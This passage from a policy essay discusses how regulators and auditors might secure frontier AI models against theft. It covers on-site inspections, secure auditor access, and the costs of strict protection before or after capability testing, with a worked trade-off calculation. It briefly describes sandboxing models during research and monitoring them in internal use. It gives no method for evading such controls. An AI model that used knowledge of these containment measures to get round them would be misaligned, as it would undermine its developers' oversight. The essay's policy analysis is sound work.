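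If companies had to file every document with the regulator, sensitive details could be stolen or leaked from the regulator's files. The most sensitive pages could instead stay at the company, where inspectors would read them. The regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of each document, like those that allowlists use to identify programs, so that it could detect any later changes. Inspectors would take away their conclusions and a list of required repairs but leave the technical details at the company.

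*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that public transparency is not enough to verify developers' safety and security, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential. It recommends giving independent auditors deep but secure access to non-public information. Its four assurance levels range from audits of limited duration to continuous checks meant to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require more access, which creates more ways for information to leak. Developers should not have to give outsiders continuous access to every research model, but the case for doing so is much stronger when a model could automate AI research.

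Outside testers can use the same isolated cluster as the staff. They could bring their own questions, query the biology model on site and leave with scores. The developer should not be able to see the questions in advance, or it might prepare the model for them. Testers who want to study the model's internal workings would need more access, which the developer could give to two or three people under supervision.

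Removing names from published findings would help less than it does in larger industries because there are so few frontier developers. Khan counts roughly five. A spy who reads in an annual report that one developer has no working egress limit has about a one-in-five chance of guessing which, and may be able to work it out from job advertisements. The regulator should publish such findings only after the developer has fixed the problem.

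There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about American internal models than American leaders do. If strict secrecy keeps the government from learning anything about a model, officials can't prepare for its theft or judge whether the developer is guarding it well.

### Protecting a model before anyone has tested it

Most of these rules would tie protection to what a model can do, which nobody knows until researchers test it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after only a few days of tests in August, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The model was already as capable, and as worth stealing, before those tests.

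A regulator could require strict protection for every new model until tests show that the protection can safely be relaxed, or require it only once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer makes twenty new models a year, two of them are dangerous, and testing takes three weeks per model. If strict protection begins only once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the two dangerous models spend a total of six weeks under ordinary protection. If every model starts under strict protection, the 18 harmless models spend a total of 54 weeks under it unnecessarily.

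Starting with strict protection is then worthwhile if a week of exposure for a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as a week of needless restrictions. That seems very likely for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but it probably isn't true of one that is only a little better at coding. If the strict rules also stretch testing from three weeks to four, the needless restrictions rise to 72 weeks and the required ratio rises to twelve. A cluster designed for quick tests therefore makes the strict rule much easier to defend.

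The two rules also create different incentives. A developer whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look hard for one. A developer that must start with strict protection has a reason to test promptly, but also to run easy tests and declare the model safe. Either rule therefore needs someone outside the company to check whether the tests were good enough.

Strict protection for every model would be wasteful, because developers know a lot about a model before they test it, including how much computing its training will take, what data they will use and whether they have removed its refusals. They can also forecast its abilities from earlier models. A model trained on biological data, or with much more computing than earlier models, should be in the isolated cluster from its first day. A small variant of a harmless model could start under ordinary protection,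 with a quick test to confirm the forecast.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar sequence. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them internally. The same cluster also needs limits on who can log in and what can leave, because sandboxes don't keep spies out.

After the tests, a harmless model could move to the ordinary cluster, and a dangerous one would stay where it is. Staff would repeat the tests after training the model further or giving it new tools. If testing needs more time, the developer should have to ask for an extension and keep the model in the cluster in the meantime. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive to test slowly, because the protection would end at the deadline even if no one yet knew what the model could do.

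All this assumes the cluster already exists, but secure data centres take years to build, as Arnold also notes. A developer that waits for a dangerous result before starting to build will have to either stop work on the model or continue with protection it knows is too weak. The duty to build should therefore apply to any company planning a frontier training run, whatever its current models can do.
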